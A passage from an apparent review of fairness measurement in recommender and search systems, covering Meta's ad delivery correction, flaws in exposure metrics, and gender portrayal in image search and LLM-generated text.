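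In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical advertisements for hair products, golf, education, insurance and financial services. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which turned the system on. In all 18 pairs used in the tests on race, the variance was above 0.1 for the advertisement without the system and below 0.1 for the one with it.

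Outsiders can't see Meta's target, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This made those advertisements likely to look close to the target, which weakens the results. Still, the unlabelled versions were consistently much further away.

With Meta's correction system on, each advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement, which is levelling down. When the researchers instead split the same budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

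The metric also counts impressions when it should count people. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a perfect score against an equal target. Because Meta checks gender and race separately, an advertisement could meet equal targets for both by reaching equal numbers of Black men and white women and no Black women. Ekstrand and colleagues describe the same gap in discrimination law, which Kimberlé Crenshaw criticised for overlooking Black women who were denied promotions that Black men and white women received.

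Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. In the researchers' test, the audience for the hair advertisement was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the advertisement was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit. The correction therefore seems weaker where the settlement doesn't require it, though one hair advertisement is limited evidence about real job advertisements.

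### Changing a name in a request

Language models allow a more direct test of steering because users can describe themselves in words. A researcher sends the same request several times, changing only a name or a stated attribute, and compares the recommendations. This resembles the individual fairness criterion because it compares users who differ only in a detail that should not matter.

Herlihy and colleagues describe a study by Shen and colleagues of a conversational recommender built on a language model. Names associated with the Black community tended to lower the price range of the restaurants it recommended. It was also more likely to recommend casinos and dive bars to users it could assume were gay. Neither a name nor a presumed sexual orientation is evidence of what a person can afford or how they want to spend an evening.

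Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the size of an effect is easy to misjudge. Suppose a model recommends ten restaurants, and changing the user's name replaces five of them. If asking again with the same name replaces three, the change of name accounts for about two of the five differences. The overlap between lists also doesn't show whether one group gets worse options. To learn that, a researcher has to compare features such as price, pay or seniority.

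It can also be right for a system to change its recommendations based on a person's attributes. Herlihy and colleagues give the example of a search for "books for teenagers", which reveals the intended reader's age. A system that ignored that age would serve the user badly. They see the risk in systems that infer an attribute wrongly and then rely on it too heavily. A correct inference can also cause problems. Even if people with a certain name choose cheaper restaurants on average, the name is a poor guide to one diner's budget, and the system could ask the diner instead.

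The most useful distinction is between what users say they want and what the system assumes about people like them. Someone who asks for halal restaurants should get a different list from someone who doesn't, but the system shouldn't treat a name that suggests a Muslim background as a request for halal food. The standard should be stricter for jobs and housing. A woman who mentions her gender while asking for engineering vacancies should see the same ones as a man with the same experience, unless she asks for something specific, such as a programme for women returning to work.

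If a system gives the same recommendations when only the user's name changes, that is weak evidence of fairness. A system that ignores names may still respond to a neighbourhood or school that reveals much the same information. Names are also imperfect substitutes for race because they can suggest age and class. Identical lists can still serve groups unequally. A list of ten steakhouses is less useful to a group with many vegetarians than to a group with few, even if the system knows nothing about who is asking.

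## What exposure metrics fail to measure

A recommender can give a group of providers its fair share of exposure, by one of the metrics described earlier, and still treat the group badly. Sometimes the metric is flawed, because its best value is unattainable or another metric gives the opposite result for the same lists. In other cases the metric is sound, but the exposure brings the providers no more jobs or sales.

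### Scores that no list can reach

Theresia Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, examines the numerical faults in detail. Much of it concerns fairness between individual items, meaning how evenly a system spreads recommendation slots across the whole catalogue. Measuring this requires no group labels.

Suppose a music app has 100 songs and five listeners, and each listener gets a list of ten. There are 50 places, so at least 50 songs can't appear. *Jain's index*, which comes from research on computer networks, scores the spread as:

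J = (number of places)² / (number of songs × Σ cᵢ²)

Here cᵢ is the number of lists that include song i. In theory J runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is fair. In this app, the highest possible J is 0.5, when 50 songs appear once each, and the lowest is 0.1, when all five listeners get the same ten songs. A score of 0.3 is therefore halfway between the worst and best possible results, although it looks poor on the theoretical scale. The Gini index, for which 0 is fair, can only be between 0.5 and 0.9 here.

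Having enough places doesn't always help. Four places don't divide equally among three songs, so one song appears twice and J can't exceed 0.89.

Rampisela's remedy is to rescale each score:

rescaled score = (score − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

Rescaling never changes which of two systems scores higher on the same data. In a large catalogue, it also hardly changes the low end of the scale. With 2,823 artists and lists of ten, the worst possible J is 0.004 instead of 0. Rescaling matters more for an insurer with 40 products, where the worst possible J is 0.25.

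### Undefined and insensitive measures

Some measures cannot always be computed. *Entropy* adds up −pᵢ × log pᵢ over all items, where pᵢ is item i's share of the places. An item that never appears has a share of zero, and zero has no logarithm. Every model in Rampisela's main comparison left some items out, so the original formula failed for every model and dataset. Dropping those items from the sum fixes the formula without changing the idea behind it, and has the same effect as the usual convention in information theory of treating 0 × log 0 as 0.

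*Qualification fairness* is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list, so it ignores how often each item appears. Suppose three users are each recommended two songs from a catalogue of five. In one case, songs 1, 2 and 3 appear twice each. In another, song 1 appears three times, song 2 twice and song 3 once. Qualification fairness is 0.6 in both cases, while Jain's index falls from 0.6 to 0.51.

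The *fraction of satisfied items* is the share of items that appear at least a minimum number of times. That minimum is the number of places divided by the number of items, rounded down. The music app has 50 places for 100 songs, so the minimum is zero. Even songs that nobody sees count as satisfied, and the app scores a perfect 1 whatever it recommends. Rampisela warns against using this measure when there are more items than places, as in some very large public datasets.

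Other measures rate almost everything as fair. *All-users-to-individual-item disparity* averages, over the catalogue, the squared difference between each item's average exposure and the exposure a random ranking would give it. In one of Rampisela's tests, 1,000 users all get the same ten items out of 10,000. The score is about 0.0003, where 0 is perfectly fair, because the average includes 9,990 items whose exposure differs very little from random. A related measure makes the comparison separately for each user. When each user gets only one list, it gives every model the same score, because every list has the same ten weights and the score doesn't depend on which items receive them.

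### How far the measures agree

Rampisela compared the measures on six datasets covering music, films, books and Amazon products. The seven recommendation methods ranged from a list of the most popular items to neural networks. These are the results for four methods on the Last.fm music data, with lists of ten and the repaired version of entropy:

| Measure | Fair score | Most popular | BPR | NGCF | MultiVAE |
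|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 1 | 0.005 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.134 |
| Fraction of satisfied items | 1 | 0.010 | 0.172 | 0.179 | 0.231 |
| Qualification fairness | 1 | 0.010 | 0.428 | 0.399 | 0.683 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.096 | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.763 |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.995 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.781 |
| All-users disparity | 0 | 0.00067 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |

The same recommendation lists from MultiVAE, a neural network, score from 0.13 to 0.76 on the measures for which 1 is fair. Someone who saw only the entropy score might think the service treated artists reasonably evenly, while someone who saw only Jain's index would think the opposite.

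The measures agree more on which systems are fairer. Rampisela checked this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures rank the systems in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. Most pairs of measures had a tau of at least 0.71 on the music data and 0.81 on the MovieLens film data. But some of the seven systems are easy to tell apart. When two systems are close, the choice of measure can decide which one ranks as fairer. For example, Jain's index ranks NGCF above BPR, but qualification fairness reverses that order.

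A single popular item also affects the measures differently. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 10,000 items, one item goes to every user and the other 9,000 recommendation slots go to items that appear once each. Qualification fairness is then 0.90 and the Gini index is 0.19, both fairly good scores, but Jain's index is 0.01 because it squares the counts, which makes the popular item outweigh the other 9,000.

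In the thesis, Rampisela recommends the original measures only for comparing systems, and the rescaled ones for judging how fair a single system is. Rampisela advises against using the two disparity measures or a measure that compares only items that appear in at least one user's list. On the Last.fm data, a system that showed 1% of the artists scored as fairer on that measure than one that showed 15%.

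Measures that take relevance into account are less consistent with one another. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on four datasets, using four recommenders with and without a step that moves neglected items up the list. The measures included versions of the attention measure by Biega and colleagues and the envy measure by Saito and Joachims. The attention measure usually rated more accurate systems as fairer. On data from a video service, the attention and envy measures ranked the systems in nearly opposite orders, with a tau of −0.71.

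Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because attention in proportion to relevance and freedom from envy are different goals, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. The ranges of the scores are harder to defend. On a large film dataset, between 91% and 99% of the films that somebody wanted were at least 10% worse off than under a random shuffle, depending on the system. A measure based on expected exposure scored all of those systems 0.000, which would mean that they were almost perfectly fair.

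Rampisela and colleagues suggest measuring fairness and relevance separately. Rampisela's later thesis combines the two by calculating the best trade-offs that a dataset allows, then measuring how far a system is from a chosen trade-off.

Group metrics are no more consistent. Raj and Ekstrand applied them to four book recommenders and to systems from shared tests of scholarly search, and metrics that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. The most consistent pair, expected exposure loss and attention-weighted rank fairness with an equal target, correlated positively in all four experiments. The results are good evidence that the metrics aren't interchangeable. But two of the experiments had only four or five systems, so chance could have changed their correlations a lot, and the results are weak evidence about any particular pair.

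Raj and Ekstrand also had trouble with ratios, which can become infinite. A ratio that also divides by relevance may be undefined for a search in which one group has no relevant items.

### Properties of the group metrics

*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 properties that a group metric might be expected to have and checks 11 metrics against them, using proofs and simulations. Attention-weighted rank fairness and the three versions of prefix fairness had only one of these properties, scores that stay within fixed limits.

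Exposure metrics can rate a ranking as fairer when it puts a small group last. In a list of nine men and one woman, the woman's target is 10% of the exposure. With logarithmic weights, she gets 6% at rank 10 and 22% at rank 1. If the metric is the distance from the target, the list scores 0.04 with her last and 0.12 with her first, so putting her last looks much fairer. Schumacher and colleagues found that when one group is small, nearly all the metrics they plotted give a score closer to the ideal for putting that group last than for putting the large group last. They urge caution with these metrics where a minority already faces discrimination.

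Exposure scores also depend on the length of the list, so the same treatment can look milder in a longer one. If half of the people listed are women and every woman is ranked below every man, the women get 35% of the exposure in a list of ten and 38% in a list of 100.

Adding a constant to every relevance score can also change which group appears favored under metrics that use relevance, even though the order of the items stays the same. Data processing often includes a step like this. In two of five searches for Wikipedia articles, it moved all four relevance-based metrics from one side of their fair value to the other.

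Schumacher and colleagues don't expect any metric to have all 13 properties, and some of the properties conflict with practical needs. A training algorithm needs a score that reaches its maximum or minimum when the ranking is fair, but such a score can't show which group is disadvantaged. *Pairwise statistical parity* compares how often members of each group rank above members of the other. It did best in their tests of full rankings but, like pairwise accuracy, it counts a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom. It also requires a full ranking, while a recommender usually shows only a small part of its catalogue.

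Raj and Ekstrand consider attention-weighted rank fairness the most useful metric for single lists because it can handle several groups and uncertain membership. It did poorly in Schumacher and colleagues' tests, but those tests assumed two groups with known members, so they did not measure either ability.

A good group score can hide large differences between individuals. Rampisela compared the quality of recommendations for two hand-picked groups of users, one with 11 people and the other with 901. The Gini index was 0.04 between the groups and 0.45 across all individuals, because quality varied widely within each group.

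### Missing group labels

Group metrics require data on who belongs to which group, and this is often missing, as it is for most of the books in the Amazon and GoodReads datasets.

Suppose a list of ten books has women authors at ranks 2, 5 and 8, men at ranks 1, 4 and 9, and authors of unknown gender at the other four ranks. If an evaluator ignores the unknown authors, women get 43% of the exposure. Their true share is 29% if all the unknown authors are men and 62% if all are women, so the list could favour either group.

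Raj and Ekstrand describe two ways to handle items without group labels. An evaluator can count these items when calculating attention and leave them out afterwards, or can treat "unknown" as another group. Neither recovers the missing information. Leaving the items out assumes that unlabelled authors are like labelled ones, which is doubtful if well-known authors are more likely to have a complete library record. Missing labels were also one reason Raj and Ekstrand excluded prefix fairness from their experiment. The metric first checks a list at the tenth item with a known group, so it rates any list with fewer than ten such items as perfectly fair.

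Guessing the group labels causes a different error. Suppose women get 30% of a site's exposure, and software guesses gender correctly 80% of the time for both women and men. The software will assign women 24 of their own 30 percentage points and 14 of men's 70, for a total of 38%. The gap from an even split then appears to be 12 points instead of 20. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this, but the rates may differ between groups and between countries.

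Measures for individual items avoid the problem because they ignore groups, so they also can't show whether the neglected items come mostly from women.

### Fair ranking after unfair retrieval

An exposure metric calculated on the ranker's candidates leaves out everyone the retrieval stage dropped. Suppose a hiring site has 50 suitable men and 50 suitable women. Retrieval passes on 40 of the men and 10 of the women, and the ranker gives each of these 50 people the same expected exposure. Among the ranker's candidates, the ratio of women's mean exposure to men's is 1. Among all 100 suitable people, women get 20% of the exposure and the ratio is 0.25.

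The ranker could compensate by giving each remaining woman four times the exposure of each man. The two groups would then have equal total exposure, so a group metric would show parity even if it were computed over all 100 people. But 40 of the 50 suitable women would still get no exposure.

To detect whether suitable people from one group are filtered out more often than those from another, the site has to record how many from each group get through each stage. Outside auditors can rarely do this because they see only the final list.

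### Feedback loops

The items a recommender shows affect the data it is later trained on. A song that an app never shows gets no plays there, so the next model may predict little interest in it. A metric that compares exposure with predicted relevance will then score the song's low exposure as fair. Offline tests can have the same problem because, as Rampisela notes, evaluators usually count unrated items as irrelevant.

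Equal exposure doesn't necessarily stop a gap between groups from growing. Suppose a social network makes 1,000 suggestions a week from each of two groups, A and B, and users accept 30% of the suggestions from A and 20% of those from B. Both groups start with 1,000 connections. After ten weeks, A has 4,000 and B has 3,000. If users prefer to connect with people who already have many connections, the gap will grow faster.

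Mathematicians study this kind of process with a *Pólya urn*, which holds balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely in the next draw. Chance results in the first few draws can therefore have a lasting effect on the proportions of the two colours.

*Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this urn to model the "people you may know" suggestions on large social networks. In this model, common rules for equalising exposure or usefulness looked fair in aggregate but failed to stop the system from amplifying bias in the long term. The result depends on assumptions about how people respond to suggestions, but it is still a reason not to treat a one-off gain, such as the rise in invitations in LinkedIn's test,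 as permanent.

Most of Rampisela's experiments cover a single round of recommendations. In the thesis, Rampisela proposes future work on fairness over many rounds and on testing with live systems, which is still rare.

### From exposure to hiring

Providers also depend on what people do after seeing them. Suppose recruiters interview 10% of the men whose profiles they see and 5% of the equally suitable women. If both groups get equal exposure, the men get two thirds of the interviews, and the women would need twice the men's exposure to get as many.

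In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) tested the link between exposure and hiring with a large user study. They used data from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked participants to choose candidates as an employer would. Fair ranking generally led participants to select more candidates from under-represented groups, but how well it worked depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles.

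The participants were not hiring for themselves, and real employers might read the profiles more carefully or have stronger prejudices. The study supports the claim that exposure can help, but it doesn't show that a given increase in exposure leads to a matching increase in jobs. A hiring site would therefore have to count interviews and offers as well.

### What providers say about fairness

Researchers have usually designed these metrics without asking the people they are meant to protect. For *Recommend Me?* (2024), Smith, Satwani and colleagues held four online focus groups with 13 providers. Six were creators who post on sites such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and seven used dating apps, where the recommended item is a person's own profile. The participants described unfair experiences, agreed on goals and then each proposed at least one metric. For each metric, they had to specify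 the data it needed, the groups it would compare and how they would know the platform had become fair.

Many of the complaints were about too little exposure, which most provider metrics are designed to detect. But participants also complained about too much exposure, and about not understanding the algorithm well or having much control over it. One dating app user found it hard to judge fairness without "a good understanding of how the algorithm works overall", but giving users a better explanation would not improve any exposure metric.

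Smith and colleagues also found that providers' preferences can conflict with one another and with the company's goals. Their 13 participants were mostly white and mostly women, and were too few to show how common each complaint is. Other user studies had similar findings, however. According to Rampisela's thesis, people in those studies expressed some ideas of fairness that were closer to privacy, inclusion and transparency than to what offline measures usually capture.

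### What an imperfect metric can detect

Despite these faults, an exposure metric can still reveal a large disparity. In the Last.fm data, the list of popular artists shows 27 of the 2,823 artists (about 1%), while MultiVAE shows 68%. Every measure that Rampisela could compute puts MultiVAE ahead, except the one that gives all models the same score. The measures rank BPR and NGCF differently because those two systems are nearly equal.

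A site can also detect a large gap in exposure when some authors' genders are unknown. If women get 10% of the exposure and authors of unknown gender get 15%, women's true share is at most 25%, far less than half, even if every unknown author is a woman.

*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) draws on five studies with more than 100 users, providers, practitioners and experts to argue for imperfect evaluation on practical grounds. Companies have limited time and information, and Smith uses the term *pragmatic fairness* for working within these limits towards an evaluation that is imperfect but satisfactory. A company that waited for a perfect metric would continue ranking people without any check in the meantime.

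This argument supports using exposure metrics to find problems, but it gives little support for using them to certify that a system is fair. A very low share of exposure needs an explanation, but a share close to the target may only mean that the problem is elsewhere. For example, the hiring site that drops 40 of its 50 suitable women at retrieval could still report equal exposure every week.

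## Measuring how groups are portrayed

Even if the hiring site fixes its retrieval stage so that equally suitable men and women get equal exposure, its profile summaries may still stereotype the women. To check, a researcher has to determine whom the summaries depict and in what role or manner, and then separately determine whether the portrayal changes what anyone believes.

### What an exposure metric can supply

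An exposure metric can measure who is depicted if the labels describe the people in the pictures rather than the photographers. Suppose an image search for "executive" returns ten pictures, with women at ranks 3, 7 and 10. Women are 30% of the people shown but get 25% of the exposure on the logarithmic curve. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that women appeared lower than men in real search results for many jobs.

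The metric would give the page the same score whether the three women were shown chairing meetings or pouring the coffee, and whether the captions called them "chief executive" or "the executive's wife". Researchers have to measure role, tone, label and context in other ways.

Katzman and colleagues sort the existing computational methods for image tagging into five families. Each can provide evidence of stereotyping:

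- *Incidence*: look for tags that are a problem in themselves, such as "boyish" and "girly".
- *Distribution*: compare how often men and women get a certain kind of tag, such as a profession.
- *Performance*: compare error rates, for example how accurately the software applies "doctor" to men and to women.
- *Perturbation*: change one detail, such as the gender of the person in otherwise similar photographs of chief executives, and see whether the tags change.
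- *Internals*: examine the model itself. A map of the pixels that influenced it may reveal that it tagged a woman as a man because of a truck in the picture.

A group's share of exposure is a distribution-based measure. Katzman and colleagues argue that no single method is definitive, because each shows a different aspect of a harm. They also advise researchers to state which harm they want to detect, since any of the five methods could be used to detect any of their four types of harm.

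### Who appears in image search results

Most of the evidence comes from image searches for occupations, because labour statistics provide a comparison. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three paid workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers then dropped searches with unclear results, which left 45 occupations. "Dishwasher", for example, mostly returned machines, and many pictures for "hairdresser" included the client.

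Kay and colleagues estimated that women would make up about 45% of the people in image search results for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men (95% confidence interval: 39% to 48%). They also found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that the results exaggerate stereotypes, so that an occupation with 75% men has even more men in its pictures. Both tendencies lower women's share of the pictures in occupations dominated by men, and they roughly cancel out in those dominated by women. In the best-known example, "CEO", women were 11% of the people in the pictures but 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

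Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the comparison with data from 2020 and estimated the figure for an evenly split occupation at 42%. They concluded that little had improved. Kay and colleagues' confidence interval includes 42%, so the two estimates are compatible with no change. Metaxa and colleagues also found that in an occupation where 22% of workers are people of colour, about the same as in the US workforce, people of colour made up 16% of those in the pictures.

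The evidence that image searches exaggerate gender stereotypes is mixed, and it is weaker than the evidence that they under-represent women. Pew, like the other studies, found men over-represented in most of the jobs it examined. But by one measure from the same study, the images were more mixed than the workplaces. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that one gender holds at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, while only 21% of the image searches had a split that uneven.

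The largest count is by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They collected 349,500 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. On their scale, −1 means all women and 1 means all men. The 685 occupations they could match to official US data averaged 0.08 in those data (about 46% women) and 0.15 in the images (about 42.5% women). The same occupations averaged zero in Google News text. The text score measures how closely a word is associated with words such as "she" and "he", so the researchers had to put it on the same scale as the face counts to compare them. They report that their results held when they used other ways of matching the scales.

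Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" instead of an occupation, using each country's main local language and a server in that country. Men's share of the top 100 images was higher in countries with more gender inequality, first in 37 countries and then, three months later, in 52. About 90% of the people shown were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland. The correlation is moderate and doesn't show the cause, which could be the pictures available in each language or Google's ranking. Kay and colleagues leave the same question open for occupations.

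Ranking alone could produce such a skew. Singh and Joachims point out that some people treat the results for "CEO" as a sample of real executives, but that sorting by relevance doesn't give a representative sample. Suppose 73% of users find a picture of a man relevant and 27% find a picture of a woman relevant. If the site has plenty of both, sorting by relevance fills the first page with men. If the site has equal numbers of each and makes exposure proportional to relevance, pictures of women get 27% of the exposure.

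These studies mostly cover searches that researchers chose, so their percentages don't show how women appear in a typical person's searches. *Perceptions in Pixels*, an audit of real queries, notes that earlier work relied on hand-picked terms, such as occupations, to uncover biased results.

### How the people appear

In a second study, Kay and colleagues asked workers to rate the top eight pictures of men and the top eight of women for each occupation. The raters found people of the occupation's majority gender slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. For instance, many pictures of women as construction workers were sexualised caricatures that almost certainly didn't show real construction workers. The ratings could also reflect the raters' prejudices against people in unexpected jobs, and the study can't separate this effect from differences in the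 pictures themselves. But if a site added more of those caricatures, women's share of exposure would rise while their portrayal got worse.

Software can measure some aspects of how people are portrayed. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) compared the size of the face with the size of the body in pictures of people. Media researchers use the term *face-ism* for the tendency to show more of men's faces and more of women's bodies. Ulloa and colleagues searched Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex for phrases such as "person" and "intelligent woman", and concluded that the results perpetuate biases against women. The ratio of face to body is easy to calculate but covers only one aspect of a portrayal. For example, a full-length photograph of a surgeon at work has a low ratio but may be respectful.

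*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found women portrayed as younger than men on every platform studied. Among celebrities whose ages are on record, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men in pictures on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. However, celebrities are a poor sample of the workforce, and these gaps partly reflect whom film studios hire.

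The comparison is less direct for ordinary occupations. The census doesn't publish age and gender together for each one, so the researchers had to compare whole industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's images the men were older. Images of high-status occupations were more likely to show men as older, although the correlation was weak (about 0.1). A page could therefore give women half of the exposure and still show younger women beside older men.

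### Effects on beliefs and choices

None of these measurements establishes that the pictures influence anyone. Kay and colleagues tested this by asking people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people a page of eight pictures with an altered mix of men and women and asked again. Their model of the second answer was:

new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × women's share of the pictures

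A page showing only women produces an estimate 7 percentage points higher than a page showing only men. Suppose somebody first guessed that 20% of CEOs are women. The model predicts that they would answer about 24% after seeing a page with 11% women, and about 25% after a page with 27% women, so correcting the results would change their belief by roughly one percentage point. People's first guesses were already fairly accurate, which left less to correct. Kay and colleagues tested only a single viewing, but they cite *cultivation theory*, which holds that long exposure to television shapes viewers' picture of reality, as a reason to expect larger effects over time.

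Vlasceanu and Amodio found much larger effects with occupations that few people know. They showed 130 Americans pages of pictures for four old trades, including "peruker" (a maker of wigs). Some pages showed 90% men, as in the searches for "person" in the most unequal countries, and others showed 50%. Beforehand, most participants thought a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, 58% of those who saw the balanced page thought a woman was more likely, compared with 31% of those who saw mostly men. Those who saw the balanced page were also more likely to pick the woman when they then chose between a male and a female candidate for the job.

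Participants knew almost nothing else about perukers, so it was reasonable to base a guess about the trade on the pictures, but less reasonable to choose a candidate that way. The experiment is good evidence that pictures can influence a choice made minutes later, but weak evidence about employers, who know their own field and have to live with the consequences of hiring someone.

In a 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, 423 participants ran live searches. Some looked up occupations in Google Images, others looked them up in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as "apple". All of them then rated how strongly they associated various occupations with women or men. On a scale from 0 to 1, the image group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of the other two groups, which hardly differed from each other. "Model", for instance, scored −0.32 after text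 searches and −0.62 after image searches, where negative scores indicate an association with women.

The same participants took a test of implicit bias, which measures how quickly people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. Those who had searched for images showed more bias than the control group, immediately and three days later. But the image group didn't differ significantly from those who had searched for text, and psychologists dispute how reliable such tests are, so the researchers call these results only suggestive.

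This experiment compares pictures with text, so it doesn't show what would happen if Google changed the mix of pictures. The experiments with altered pages are better evidence of that effect, though their pages were artificial. In a later experiment with 459 people, Guilbeault and colleagues found that searching for images of occupations also strengthened age-related gender bias in both beliefs and hiring preferences.

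Effects can differ between viewers, so a company that averages survey responses across all its users can miss an effect on the group it is most concerned about. Metaxa and colleagues showed people results for an occupation with varying proportions of women and people of colour, then asked for their impressions of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. The answers depended on both the mix of people shown and the viewer's own race and gender.

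Users' preferences may also sustain the skew. Kay and colleagues asked people to choose a picture of an occupation for a business presentation. Participants tended to pick someone of the occupation's majority gender, even after the researchers accounted for how professional or attractive each picture looked. They also gave higher ratings to pages that matched the stereotype. A ranking model trained on such choices could learn to show more stereotyped pictures.

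### What a search for "CEO" should match

Kay and colleagues describe three possible targets for a search engine, without recommending one. It could accept or exaggerate the stereotype, which users may like in the short term, match the actual workforce, or show men and women equally.

Pictures from generative models show how much the target matters. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025) compares pictures from three image generators, 100 per role, with the actual leaders of US hospitals. The table gives the percentage of men. Its last two rows give each column's average distance, in percentage points, from the actual figures and from an equal split.

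| | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen | Actual leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100 | 96 | 68 | 73 |
| Chief financial officer | 100 | 84 | 42 | 65 |
| Chief medical officer | 100 | 91 | 53 | 86 |
| Chief nursing officer | 46 | 7 | 38 | 9 |
| Distance from actual figures | 28 | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| Distance from an equal split | 39 | 41 | 10 | 29 |

Of the three models, Midjourney is the closest to the actual workforce and the furthest from equality. Imagen is by far the closest to equality, but it greatly overrepresents male chief nurses and female chief medical officers compared with the actual workforce. Reporting only one of the two distances could make either model look the fairest.

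Matching the workforce suits a reader who wants to know what executives are like now, but a global search engine still has to choose which country and year to match. Small groups also rarely appear under this target. If a group makes up 1% of executives, a site that shows ten pictures per page will leave it out of about nine pages in ten, even though the results are statistically accurate.

An equal split is easier to defend for someone choosing an illustration or a teenager exploring careers, since both want examples of who can do the job. A reader who takes the page as a sample might wrongly conclude that women already have an equal place in boardrooms, and so underestimate the barriers they face. A search engine could reduce this risk by showing the actual percentage of women next to the pictures.

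For "person", an equal split between men and women nearly matches the real-world proportion, because about half of all people are women. A page of results with 90% men misses both targets, so it is easier to criticise than a page of mostly male executives.

Another option is to base the target on relevance, as in the example from Singh and Joachims, but the target could then reflect users' preference for stereotyped pictures.

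### From search to recommendation

Researchers know much less about portrayal in recommendations than in search. To study a search engine, they can type the same word many times and compare the results with labour statistics. A recommendation feed has no search term, and each user sees a different feed. Kay and colleagues left personalisation out of their study, and Guilbeault and colleagues avoided it by using new accounts with no history. Ekstrand and colleagues note that even in search, document presentation and query suggestions have received less attention than ranking.

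In *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022), Raj and Ekstrand looked for gender stereotypes about children's products in shopping sites' query suggestions and search results. They compiled a list of toys and other items that earlier research had linked to such stereotypes, then checked for those links on the sites. They found stereotypes on several sites, though they described their methods as preliminary.

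Such a stereotype can appear even when the pictures show no people. If a shop shows toy kitchens for the search "gifts for girls" and chemistry sets for "gifts for boys", the stereotype is in how it matches products to search words. It is unclear what the results should be, since a parent may be shopping for a girl who has asked for a toy kitchen. An auditor could compare the suggestions for a search that doesn't mention gender, where the shop has less reason to assume one.

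Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, has deployed one of the few documented systems for changing who appears in recommendations. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system diversifies skin tones in beauty and fashion content, both in search and in recommendations. It identifies requests that call for diversification, retrieves pictures with a range of skin tones, and balances diversity against predicted usefulness in the final ranking.

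The project's main measure of diversity is the share of requests for which the top results include every skin-tone group. In tests on the live site, the project increased this share with a neutral or positive effect on the measures of usefulness. But a page of ten pictures passes even if seven show people from one group and the other three groups have one picture each. The measure also doesn't account for what the people are doing. The project is good evidence that a large site can show a wider range of people without losing users' interest, but it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

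The belief experiments don't fill that gap, because they tested people who had just searched for an occupation. A feed shows a few pictures of many kinds each day, often to someone who isn't looking for information about a group. Repetition might make a feed's effect larger, or inattention might make it smaller.

### When a model writes the queries, captions and labels

A conventional recommender mostly chooses among things people have made, but a generative model can also write text that no provider supplied and no user requested. Herlihy and colleagues collected examples of such text from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.

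Some of the errors erase the group a user asked about. One example is a search for "bi pride outfit ideas" that leads to gay pride shirts. In another case, the researchers tried to prevent stereotyping by telling a model never to mention sensitive attributes, then asked it to expand the search "outfits for women 50+". The model suggested phrases such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style", which left out both the age and the gender the user had specified.

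Other errors come from assumptions about people. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o for fashion products for a 25-year-old trader without giving a gender, its list included a men's watch. A search for "food for short men" produced the suggestion "best diet for increasing height", which implies that short men want to be taller. When GPT-4o wrote travel tips for "Ali" and "Michael", it told Ali to verify his documents and Michael to organise his. This difference could be due to chance, since the comparison uses only one answer for each name.

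Captions can single people out even when every word is polite. In one caption, GPT-4o described a group of women as "diverse" and their diversity as adding to the picture's "vibrancy". Its caption for another group of women, at a party, didn't mention skin tone. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that readers may find the contrast "othering", because it implies that one group's appearance is remarkable and the other's is normal. A reviewer has to compare the two captions to notice this, since neither would look suspicious alone.

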